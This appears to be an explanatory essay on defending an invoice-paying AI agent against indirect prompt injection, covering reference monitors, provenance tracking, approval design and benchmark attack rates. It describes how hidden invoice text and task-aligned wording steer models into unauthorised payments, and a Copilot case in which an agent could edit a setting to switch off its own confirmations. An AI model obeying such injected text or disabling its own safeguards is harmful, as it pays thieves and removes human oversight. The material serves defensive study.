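# Securing a tool an AI agent must keep when the agent can be tricked into using it

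## A dangerous tool that cannot be removed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, with limited human involvement. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes each cycle as observing, deciding and acting. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, read a file or pay a bill. In a tool call, the model asks to run a named function with particular values, such as pay(account, amount), and a surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the request. Many tools do little harm when misused, but a tool that moves money can do a lot, and a company that wants an agent to handle its bills has to provide one.

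Companies already sell such agents. SAP's *AUTONOMOUS FINANCE* page advertises one that processes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. Ramp, which sells spending-management software, launched agents in October 2025 for coding invoices, approving them and processing the payments. Its chief technology officer spoke of "nearing 100% automation in certain cases", according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Adds AI Agents for Invoice Processing*.

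### One invoice, from inbox to bank

A mid-sized company's accounts-payable agent might pay 500 supplier invoices a month, 490 of them to bank accounts the company has paid before. The other 10 payments would go to new accounts because the supplier is new or has switched banks.

One of these invoices arrives as a PDF attached to an email. The agent reads both and extracts the supplier, amount, due date and bank details. A false account number can enter at this step in two ways. The invoice may be a forgery, or a genuine one that a thief has altered, in which case the agent correctly copies a false number. Or the email, the PDF or a web page the agent consults may contain text that steers the model towards a number from somewhere else.

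The next step is payment building, which means filling in the payee, account, amount and date. It is separate from authorising and sending the payment. The model writes the account number into the call at this step, and it can write the wrong one even when nothing is wrong with the invoice.

Then a person, a rule or a second model approves the draft or stops it. Approvers seldom enter a new account number, but they can approve a false one, and probably will if they can compare it only with the same forged invoice. Checking it against the company's supplier file is better, unless a thief has already got false bank details into that file. After approval, the company's system sends the instruction to its bank. If the agent can still edit the draft between approval and sending, an attacker could also trick it into changing the payment then.

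Settlement comes last, when the payer's bank pays the payee's bank. This step adds no new number, but the time to stop the payment may run out. The Federal Reserve's *Unpacking clearing and settlement* explains that in real-time gross settlement, the banks settle each transaction individually and in full at the time of the payment. With what the Federal Reserve calls an instant payment, the receiver has the funds immediately, at any hour.

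### How an agent becomes a confused deputy

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. The attack is called indirect when the attacker never interacts with the agent and only writes something that the agent later fetches during legitimate work.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an attacker's data as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix in advance what counts as command and what counts as data. A language model does not enforce this separation. It receives instructions and documents as one run of text and uses all of it to predict the next token, a word or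 piece of a word. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

How often prompt injection succeeds varies widely between models and attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, still lists prompt injection as the top risk to language-model applications, although recorded incidents are limited.

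A successful injection turns an agent into a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to misuse it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it because it had permission to write in that directory.

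Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Making the compiler check for forbidden file names looked hopeless, because the billing file was not the only sensitive one and the rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Hardy favoured using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and could do so only for files the user had the right to write.

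The accounts-payable agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it holds the company's authority to pay but takes the account number from a stranger. *Silent Egress* (2026) identifies one respect in which the agent's position is worse: a traditional deputy is unclear about whom it serves, whereas the agent is unclear about what its principal meant. Somebody asked it to deal with the invoice, so an instruction inside the invoice can pass for part of the job. David C adds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable".

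Some researchers define "confused deputy" more narrowly. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the problem arises only when the logged-in user lacks a permission that the agent has, as when an employee asks for everyone's salary and the agent, which can read the personnel database, provides them. The invoice case would fall outside that definition because the clerk who set the agent to work is authorized to pay suppliers. The broader sense fits better here, because the party without authority is whoever wrote the hostile text. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat injection this way in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, as untrusted content borrowing the human user's authority. They also point out that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

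### Taking the tool away

The surest way to keep an agent from being tricked into causing harm is to give it less authority. If the agent has no payment function, injected text cannot make it call one. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* puts this first in its list of preventive measures. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read it but not to send or delete it, so its developer should leave those functions out. Infosecurity Magazine reported that excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, has since moved from sixth place to third on OWASP's list. In OWASP's announcement of the new list (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity described the work as "to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

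Removing a tool works only if the agent can no longer produce the tool's effect, though, and sometimes it still can. *Reachability, Not Observation*, a 2026 paper on containment, sorted the tools in one coding agent's session into ten classes of effect. For each class, the researchers removed every named tool that could produce it. They found that the agent could still produce half the classes of effect because it still had a shell, a tool that runs other commands. Similarly, an accounts-payable agent that lost its payment function could still make payments if it kept a browser logged in to the bank.

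The company with 500 invoices can't solve the problem by removing the payment tool, because its agent's job is to pay and harmful payments go through the same function as legitimate ones. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Nobody would give a random correspondent access to the payment system, so a model that reads random correspondence shouldn't have access either. This is sound advice, but following it strictly would prevent the agent from paying invoices. The company could have one model read the invoices and another pay them, but the first would still have to pass the account number to the second.

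Not deploying the agent is a real option. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a plain reading, that rules out letting an agent pay suppliers unsupervised. David C also thinks a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. SAP and Ramp are selling agents for this work anyway, so their customers have to work out which safeguards to put around the tool.

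### Having a tool and being allowed a particular call

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates two controls that people often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools are available to the agent. ("Capability" here means access to a function, without the built-in limits of Hardy's references.) Per-call authorization determines whether a specific call, with its specific values, may run in the current context. Checking the format of the values can't replace per-call authorization, because a format check rejects a garbled account number but accepts a thief's correctly formatted one.

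Mellafe Zuvic then read the public source code of three widely known kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose the agent's tools, but by default none of them checks the values in a tool call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. Developers can add their own check. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may do more checking.

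Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call the attack that exploits this gap within-tool hijacking. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, and injected text from another source proposes paying $100 to a different account. A filter on tool names would miss the attack because the tool is the same. Their defense allows the payment only if the recipient's account comes from the bill the user specified. This blocks an account number injected from another source, but it would not stop a forged bill that contains a false account number.

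Most per-call checks on payments need an allowlist, which is a list of permitted values, here verified supplier accounts, kept where the model cannot change it. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no entry may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because the injection that corrupts the call could then corrupt the list as well. The check also has to run on every call. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system evaluates permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker can exploit the stale "allow" decision later.

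For the 490 invoices to known accounts, an allowlist provides most of the protection. Software can check that the account number in the draft matches the supplier's entry, though a dishonest supplier could still inflate the amount. The agent could even just pick a supplier and leave ordinary software to look up the number, which is close to Hardy's remedy. For the other 10, the list has an outdated entry or none, so somebody has to add the new number. That number usually comes from an email or an invoice, which an attacker can write. Most of the difficulty is therefore in 2% of the month's payments, or 120 a year.

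### Drafts that nobody checks

Letting the agent draft payments while something else sends them helps only if each draft is checked before it reaches the bank, and the check must rely on something other than the agent's own reading of the invoice. OWASP suggests this kind of split for mail, with the assistant drafting and the user reviewing every message and pressing "send". Suppose instead that the agent fills a folder with draft payments, and a scheduled program sends whatever is in the folder at five o'clock. The agent has no sending tool, but a false account number still reaches the bank a few hours later.

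The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical attack on a company that lets an agent manage procurement approvals. The agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every recorded action.

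### Three meanings of "secured"

A company that asks whether its payment tool is secure may mean any of three things by "secure." The strictest is that nobody ever gets the agent to misuse the tool, so a single payment to a thief would violate this standard. Proofs about checks are meant to meet it under exactly stated conditions.

A more modest meaning is that misuse can happen but the loss is limited. For example, software outside the model could limit payments to new or changed accounts to $10,000 each and 10 a month. The company could then lose at most $100,000 a month through such payments, though a thief might succeed every month. Mellafe Zuvic claims this general kind of containment for a per-call check, which limits what a compromised model can do through the tools it covers but doesn't make the model harder to trick. OWASP likewise lists rate limits among measures that reduce damage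 without preventing it.

The last meaning of securing the tool is that somebody catches the misuse in time to reverse it. The time available depends on the payment system and on who is watching. An instant payment leaves very little, and an unpaid supplier may take weeks to complain.

In practice, a safeguard can meet one of these standards and fail another. A company with a low ceiling may decide to accept a tool that thieves occasionally misuse, which would be a failure by the strictest standard. Even a perfect check lets money go to a thief if its allowlist contains a false entry. Each proof, experiment or fraud record therefore has to be judged by all three standards, because a good result on one may not show whether the others are met.

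Several layers of defence could help. A per-call check, run by ordinary software, decides whether each payment may go ahead, given its values. Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources and follows it into later calls, so that a check can distinguish an account number in the finance department's records from one copied out of an email. An approval gate holds the payment until a person or another system, such as a second model, allows it. Independent verification confirms the details through a source and channel that neither the attacker nor the agent controls, for instance by ringing the supplier on a number the company already had on file. Limits on the size, number and speed of payments cap what a thief can take before anyone notices. The residual risk is the chance and size of loss that remain with all of these in place, and David C expects prompt injection always to leave some.

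## What can be proved about checking a tool call

Of the layers a company can put around a payment tool, the per-call check is the easiest to prove things about, because ordinary software runs it rather than a language model. The idea dates from the early 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, which sits between programs and the resources they use and decides whether to allow each request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) listed eight design principles, including complete mediation, which requires every access to a protected object to pass a check.

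### Keeping the check out of the model's reach

Programs must be unable to bypass or alter a reference monitor, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. Size matters because a simpler design is easier to test and validate, according to *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a reference monitor built for tool calls. It is the only connection between the model and the tools, and it runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify. It has four layers of fixed rules, any of which can refuse a call, and engineers can test each layer on its own.

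A rule written into the model's prompt doesn't qualify, because an attacker's text arrives through the same channel and can override even a carefully worded rule (*Ring-0 by Default*, 2026). Asking a model to do the checking has a similar weakness. In an online game called Tensor Trust, players protect an account with a written prompt and a secret access code, and a model decides whether a visitor has given the right code. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) picked out 43 accounts from the game's records that all opened to the same 18-character input, although they had 36 different codes and each refused an ordinary wrong guess. Having ordinary software compare the input with the access code fixed this in a replay of the records. Software can compare account numbers in the same way, so checking them doesn't require a model.

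The agent must not be able to change the check. In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked the user before running terminal commands, but it could edit a settings file without asking, including a setting that turned those confirmations off. Dongol's model of this case has two fixes. One removes the agent's ability to write to the file once the agent has read untrusted text, and the other denies it access to the file altogether. For a payment agent, the equivalent files are the supplier list, the payment limits and the policy.

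*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the machine, because a monitor that handles only tool calls covers only the actions the agent declares. A company can get much of the same protection by giving its bank credentials to the payment program and never to the agent. A browser tool is then much less dangerous, because the agent has no login to use in it.

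### What the check guarantees

Suppose the runtime carries out a payment call only after software confirms that the call meets every condition in the policy. It follows directly that every payment that runs meets those conditions. This proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds even if the model is badly trained or completely under a thief's control. For example, if the policy permits payments to only 200 accounts, the agent cannot pay any other account.

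*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind that assumes nothing about how the agent behaves, but the theorem applies only if every effect passes through the monitor. The paper also explains why the check has to happen at run time. If tools can be arbitrary programs, no general procedure can decide beforehand whether one will ever do something forbidden, for the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Checking each action as the tool attempts it avoids this problem.

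*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a more detailed account, with proofs checked by the program Isabelle/HOL. Its monitor has a starting state, a function that decides each request and a function that updates the state after other events. The state lets the monitor count payments, for example, or withdraw a tool partway through a task. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and schedules when it obeys them. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure, in this relative sense, if it gives an attacker nothing that the reference agent would not also give.

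Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is secure in this sense if the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores them. The theorem covers injections that each cause a single call. It holds for any plan, but an accounts-payable agent would lose its payment tool when it opened the first invoice. A monitor that refuses everything would also be secure, as Dongol notes, so somebody has to test separately whether the agent can still do its work.

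The theorems also rest on seven assumptions about how a company deploys the agent, and some are easy to break by accident. One is that the attacker cannot write to any source the system treats as trusted. Dongol's example of a violation is a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders. A supplier file that updates itself from incoming emails would also violate this assumption, and the check would still compare account numbers with that file.

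### Calls the check cannot tell apart

Suppose a caterer that the company has never paid sends a PDF invoice for $4,200, payable to account N. The account belongs to the caterer if the invoice is genuine, or to a thief if the thief has altered the PDF. In both cases the agent makes the same call, pay(N, 4200), and the supplier file, the payment history and the limits are the same.

The check depends only on the call and these trusted records, so it must give the same answer for the genuine invoice and the altered one. Allowing the call pays the thief if the invoice was altered, while refusing it leaves the caterer unpaid if the invoice was genuine. Making the decision partly random doesn't help, because the chance of approval would be the same for both invoices.

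Better programming can't get around this. To tell the two invoices apart, the check needs a fact that differs between them, such as the caterer's answer when somebody phones to ask, and that fact has to arrive by a route the thief does not control. A check that read the whole PDF might catch a clumsy forgery, but the thief writes the PDF and can remove any difference he knows about.

*Kairos* reaches a similar conclusion about monitors in general. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where data came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block an action must therefore make mistakes, either blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks.

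Let A be the set of calls that the policy allows and I the set that the company intends. The check guarantees that no call outside A runs. An attacker who completely controls the model can still make any call in A \ I, the allowed calls that the company did not intend, so this set is the remaining exposure. The check also blocks the legitimate payments in I \ A. Tightening the policy usually shrinks A \ I but enlarges I \ A.

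Suppose the company with 500 invoices a month, 490 of them to known accounts, has 200 verified suppliers and limits each payment to $20,000. The policy allows a call if the account is on the list and the amount is within the limit. Counting in whole dollars, A contains 200 × 20,000 = 4 million different calls. The company intends at most 490 of them in a month, so by that count the policy looks almost useless.

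The check does much better at limiting who can profit. All 4 million calls pay verified suppliers, so a thief whose account is not on the list gets nothing, whatever he does to the model. A dishonest supplier could still turn a $2,000 invoice into a $20,000 payment. Neither rule limits the number of payments, so the agent could also make the same call a hundred times.

Further rules can close most of this gap. The company could require each payment to match, to the dollar, an open purchase order that its staff entered, and allow only one payment per order. Then A contains about one call per order, and the calls left in A \ I are mostly badly timed ones, such as paying before the goods arrive. However, staff would have to enter 490 purchase orders, and an invoice with an unexpected delivery charge would be held until a person looked at it.

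The 10 payments to new accounts are different, because no list contains the right account number. If the policy allows payments of up to $10,000 to any account, A includes every bank account in the country. The ceiling of 10 such payments a month still limits the monthly loss to $100,000. Cutting the limit per payment to $1,000 would reduce that maximum to $10,000, but would also block the caterer's genuine invoice for $4,200. So a ceiling can help prove that losses are bounded, which is the second meaning of "secured", but it can't prevent payments to a thief.

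All this assumes that the software allows exactly the calls its developers intended. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested 33 effective variants of harmful calls against increasingly strict monitors. A simple check of the values let through 18, a more careful version let through 6, and a monitor that tied permissions to the task let through 1. The harm that remained under the strictest monitor came from calls within the policy, such as a permitted report with false contents, and they concluded that more checking of values could not reduce it. Most of that study is simulation, but the argument about the caterer's two invoices leads to the same conclusion without relying on simulation.

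### Tracking where a value came from

Recording the source of each value gives the check more information. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proves that this can help, using two emails. In the first, the user chose the recipient and the body came from a web page, which is fine. In the second, the recipient also came from the web page, which lets a stranger decide where the message goes. A monitor that gives the whole call a single trust status must either block the first email or allow the second. A monitor with separate rules for the recipient and the body can allow the first and block the second. Similarly, a payment policy could accept an amount from an invoice but require the account number to come from the supplier file.

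Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, use this kind of tracking and also keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed CaMeL, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it runs. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the request is to pay the invoice in the caterer's latest email, the model, without seeing the email, might write a program that fetches it, extracts an account number and an amount, and calls the payment tool with both.

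An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. When a line needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values. The interpreter stores each returned value with a tag that records its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that takes the call, its values and their tags, and returns either allow or deny.

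An instruction hidden in the email therefore can't add a second payment or send a message, because the program has no line for either. It can only change the value of a variable. One of those variables is the account number, and only the payment tool's policy can block a false one.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built at Microsoft, doesn't fix the whole program beforehand. Its planning model chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, but the software around it controls what the model gets to read:

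1. Every piece of data has a label recording whether its source is trusted and who may read it.
2. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass that name to another tool. FIDES fills in the contents, with their labels, just before the call.
4. If the plan needs a detail from the contents, an isolated model without tools extracts it. The answer goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted.
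5. The planning model may open a variable and read it, but FIDES then treats the conversation as untrusted from that point on.
6. Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules and stops the call if it breaks one.

A strict rule for consequential actions requires trusted labels on the choice of tool and on every value in the call, while a loose rule requires a trusted label only on the choice of tool. Paying the caterer's invoice passes the loose rule, because the user asked for the payment and the planning model chose the tool without reading the invoice. If a thief has altered the invoice, the thief gets the money even though FIDES worked as designed. Costa and colleagues describe the same gap with a harmless example, an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. They suggest the strict rule where this gap matters.

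As an intermediate option, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. A policy can accept such an answer even though it derives from untrusted text, because a short answer has little room for hostile instructions. This suits the 490 known invoices, since the isolated model could choose one of the 200 suppliers and software could look up the account. An attacker could then at most affect which verified supplier gets paid. It would be a mistake to use this option for a question like "is this invoice genuine?", because a single wrong yes is enough to release a payment.

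### What the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES cover

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data cannot flow directly to a place where outsiders may read it. Outsiders might still infer something from which tools the agent calls. Protection against a wrong payment comes instead from the policy engine, and is only as good as the rule the company gives it.

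*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL has no comparable theorem. The CaMeL paper called formalising the system a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secret information to get past CaMeL's tracking. In the first, a program skips a step because of a secret, and a variable that the step would have changed then reveals something about the secret without being labelled secret. In the second, information leaks through the ordinary Python code around the interpreter, which the tracking does not cover.

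LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. Its designers proved in Lean, a proof checker, that the language satisfies a form of noninterference. Roughly, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change any result labelled trusted, though it can affect whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write code and run it.

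These guarantees make an agent much harder to misuse, but they only cover where data came from. A label records that an account number came from an invoice, and it is the same whether the number is true or false. So the argument about the caterer still applies, because the source is one more item in the trusted context and is the same for the genuine invoice and the altered one.

### An invoice that vouches for itself

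A more immediate problem is that the strict rule, applied literally, would block payment of all 500 invoices. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample policy that forbids any call to send money if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. Invoices are untrusted because anyone can send one, and both the account number and the amount for each payment come from an invoice.

The company can keep the rule from blocking the 490 by taking the account from the supplier file and the amount from the purchase order, so that the invoice only prompts the payment. It can't do this for the other 10, because it has no trusted record of a new supplier's account. The rule will block the caterer and every other new supplier until somebody confirms the account number.

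The problem also appears in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. With its policy checks on and no attack under way, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for a basic agent without checks. Costa and colleagues explain that many of the failures were intended, because the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

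*Environment Steering* (2026) includes a slightly looser version of the *ToolFence* rule, under which money may go only to an account number that appears in a bill the agent fetched. Because an attacker may be able to influence the bill, a model also inspects it and rejects an account number planted by a prompt injection. This check doesn't stop a forged bill, which needs no injection.

Dongol's later paper makes the same limit precise by defining relative integrity, which roughly requires that an attacker can only make the agent do things the reference agent could also do, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text of the attacker's choosing. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to make an extra payment, or to delete Bob's email afterwards, an agent that obeys violates relative integrity, because the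 reference agent would only make one payment. Obeying an instruction to change the payee doesn't violate it, because the attacker could have written his own name in the payee field and the reference agent would have paid him.

I think Dongol puts the fault in the right place, though the result may look like a defect in the definition. An attack that works equally well on the reference agent exploits a weakness in the plan, which was to pay whoever the invoice names. Making the model immune to injection wouldn't fix that, but a better plan would, for instance one that pays only known billers. Dongol proves that a payee list enforced by the monitor stops every injected payment to an account off the list, but the list doesn't stop an injection from paying a listed biller twice.

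### Who may vouch for a new account

LLMbda has an explicit operation, endorse, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. This is better than an unmarked exception in the policy because an auditor can find every place where endorse is used. Garby and colleagues prove that relaxing the trust rules in this way preserves the secrecy guarantee. But endorse only changes a label and cannot check whether the caterer owns account N, so someone has to decide when to use it.

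Accountants worked on this question long before computer scientists did. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' answer into computer security with their paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while businesses mainly need to prevent fraud and error in their records. They set out two principles for preventing fraud and error. The first, well-formed transactions, is that staff should be able to change important records only through approved programs that keep the records consistent. The second, separation of duty, is that no one person should control every step of a transaction.

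One of the paper's examples is a purchase, which has four steps: authorising the purchase order, recording that the goods have arrived, recording that the invoice has arrived, and authorising the payment. If a different person handles each step, the records should match what happened unless several of those people conspire. One person who handled all four steps could invent a purchase and pay for it.

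Clark and Wilson also required any program that takes in unchecked data from outside to either turn it into a valid record or reject it, whatever the data is. The number on the caterer's invoice is unchecked data, and an entry in the supplier file is a protected record, so entering the number in the file needs its own approved procedure. Whoever certifies such a procedure must not be allowed to run it.

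This suggests letting the accounts-payable agent draft payments but not write to the supplier file. One employee would confirm new bank details and enter them, and another would approve payments. A thief who had taken over the agent would still have to deceive the employee who maintains the file, or get a false payment past a check that compares it with the file.

The arrangement gives less protection if everyone relies on the same document. Suppose the agent fills in the form for a new supplier from a thief's PDF, and the employee compares the form with the same PDF before clicking "save". Both got the account number from the thief. Clark and Wilson worried about people conspiring, but this fraud can succeed without a conspiracy. The person who vouches for the account needs a different source of information as well as a different job.

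Software can enforce parts of this. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built for CaMeL, examines a plan before any tool runs and can reject it if a sensitive action comes before a required confirmation. It treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects safe plans too. A rule of this kind could ensure that no payment to a new account precedes the verification step, but it could not check whether the employee rang the caterer or just ticked the box.

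### What an approval has to show

A check can delay its decision. *Kairos* holds some actions back until the monitor has enough information to decide, and a payment to a new account can likewise wait for a person's approval. That approval becomes another input to the check, and the proofs depend on exactly what the person approved.

Dongol's earlier paper compares approving a tool with approving a particular call. In its example, a user approves a reply to an email, and the monitor lets the next message through, whatever it contains. An injected message carrying private data can go first and use up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply the user wanted to send. If the user approves the exact contents instead, an injected message can pass only if it is identical to the approved one. The clerk should therefore approve pay(N, 4200), never just "the next payment".

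*Agenra* (2026) is a language for authorising agents' actions, with a formally verified core. It uses up each approval before the tool runs, so the agent cannot use the same approval twice. The monitor checks that an approval exists, but the guarantee does not cover whether the reviewer judged correctly.

Even a careful reviewer needs to know what the system will really execute. Researchers on digital signatures met this problem in the 1990s. A smart card could keep a person's signing key safe, but it had no screen. The person read a document on a computer, and the card signed whatever data the computer sent it. A compromised computer could display one document and have the card sign another. Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen discussed the requirement that "what you see is what you sign" in their 1998 paper *WYSIWYS?*. A year later, Dirk Balfanz and Edward Felten argued that hand-held computers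 could make better smart cards because they have their own screens and buttons.

An agent that controls the clerk's computer is in the same position as the compromised computer. If it controls the display, it can show the caterer's account while it submits the thief's. If it can operate the input, it can press "approve" itself, so the approval doesn't show that a person was involved. The clerk therefore needs a display that the agent cannot change and a way of answering that the agent cannot imitate. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that secure approval through a computer the agent controls requires a trusted entity outside the agent's reach, typically a separate device, but that having one is not enough.

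The device would show the full account number, the payee and the amount, and sign exactly those values when the clerk presses a button. The payment program would check the signature against the call it is about to execute. If the agent edited a draft after approval, the signature would no longer match and the program would reject the call. A clerk can read every digit of ten new account numbers a month, but might not be able to do so for 500 payments.

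The signature proves that the clerk saw account N and agreed to pay it, but not that N is the caterer's account. A clerk who checks the number on the device against the altered invoice will find that they match.

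## Tests of how often models are tricked into using a tool

The proofs about checks assume that a thief controls the model completely. Tests on real models measure how often a thief can gain that control, or at least enough to cause one harmful call. These rates matter most for the payments that no fixed rule can sort, such as the 10 a month to new accounts, because the model's own resistance is one of the few protections left.

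### A bill with a hidden instruction

Most of these tests have a legitimate task, an instruction planted in something the agent will read, a harmful call that the attacker wants, and a program that checks whether the attack succeeded. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. In one of its banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The agent has tools for reading files, looking up past transactions and sending money, all connected to a simulated bank. The benchmark inserts text into the bill telling the agent to send money to the attacker's account.

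The agent then works in its usual loop until it finishes. Afterwards, ordinary software checks the simulated bank's records to see whether money went to the attacker and whether the agent paid the bill. The banking part of AgentDojo combines 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals, for 144 cases.

Checking that the agent paid the bill matters because an agent that does nothing is hard to trick. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found an extreme case of this. GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort took the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs it kept looping until it ran out of steps. The model was much more useful at low effort, where it completed 83.6% of the matching harmless tasks and took the harmful action in 3.6% of runs.

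Attack success rates also depend on what the scorer counts. AgentDojo counts transfers that the simulated bank executed, while other tests count a harmful call as soon as the model makes it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to trick agents, in which one judge checked only the tool call and another checked the agent's visible reply, for instance for whether it concealed the injection or misled the user. The stricter count, which requires an attack to pass both checks, is closer to a count of successful thefts, because a company that learns of a false payment straight away has some chance of recalling it.

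*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses three votes from a language model to judge whether some of the conditions for success were met. A payment test can usually do without a model's judgment, since software can compare the account number in the tool call with the attacker's.

In 2024, attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of AgentDojo's cases, and adding a detector lowered this to 8%. According to *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, existing tests rely on outdated attacks that don't succeed on frontier models. PromptArmor has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible because developers have had two years to train against published attacks. A success rate near zero for AgentDojo's original attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a new one. AgentDojo is still useful for comparing designs such as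 FIDES and CaMeL on the same tasks.

### Cheaper models and better disguises

Besides auditing agent kits, Mellafe Zuvic reports a 2026 test of 27 models. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind companies choose for high-volume work, attempted the unauthorised action at a mean rate of 60.3%, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Rates varied a lot within both groups. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. A company may well be tempted to use a cheap model for repetitive work such as reading 500 invoices a month.

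These rates count attempts, not completed thefts. The payments were fake, and a trial counted as a success for the attacker once the model issued the call or gave equivalent evidence of obeying. Whether money would have moved depends on the other layers of defence. A per-call check that Mellafe Zuvic tested alongside the models refused every unauthorised payment.

Separate runs compared two wordings of the same harmful request. A crude injection asked for the action outright, while a task-aligned injection presented it as a step needed to finish the user's task. The table shows the share of trials in which each model attempted the action.

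| Model | Crude injection | Task-aligned injection |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

Anyone who tested Gemma with only crude injections would have concluded it was safe. The Spanish result was the opposite, and Mellafe Zuvic leaves open whether the model resists better in Spanish or had trouble formatting its tool calls. The rise for Latam-GPT in English could be due to chance.

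The task-aligned wording is also more realistic for invoices, because a thief is unlikely to write "pay the attacker". In a mock payment agent, Mellafe Zuvic used a message resembling a routine update from a finance department, and GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini each attempted the unauthorised payout in all 10 trials. All the paired comparisons use one person's attack texts, delivered in one way in single-turn scenarios, so the exact percentages may differ for other agents. The models are also older than the best ones now on sale.

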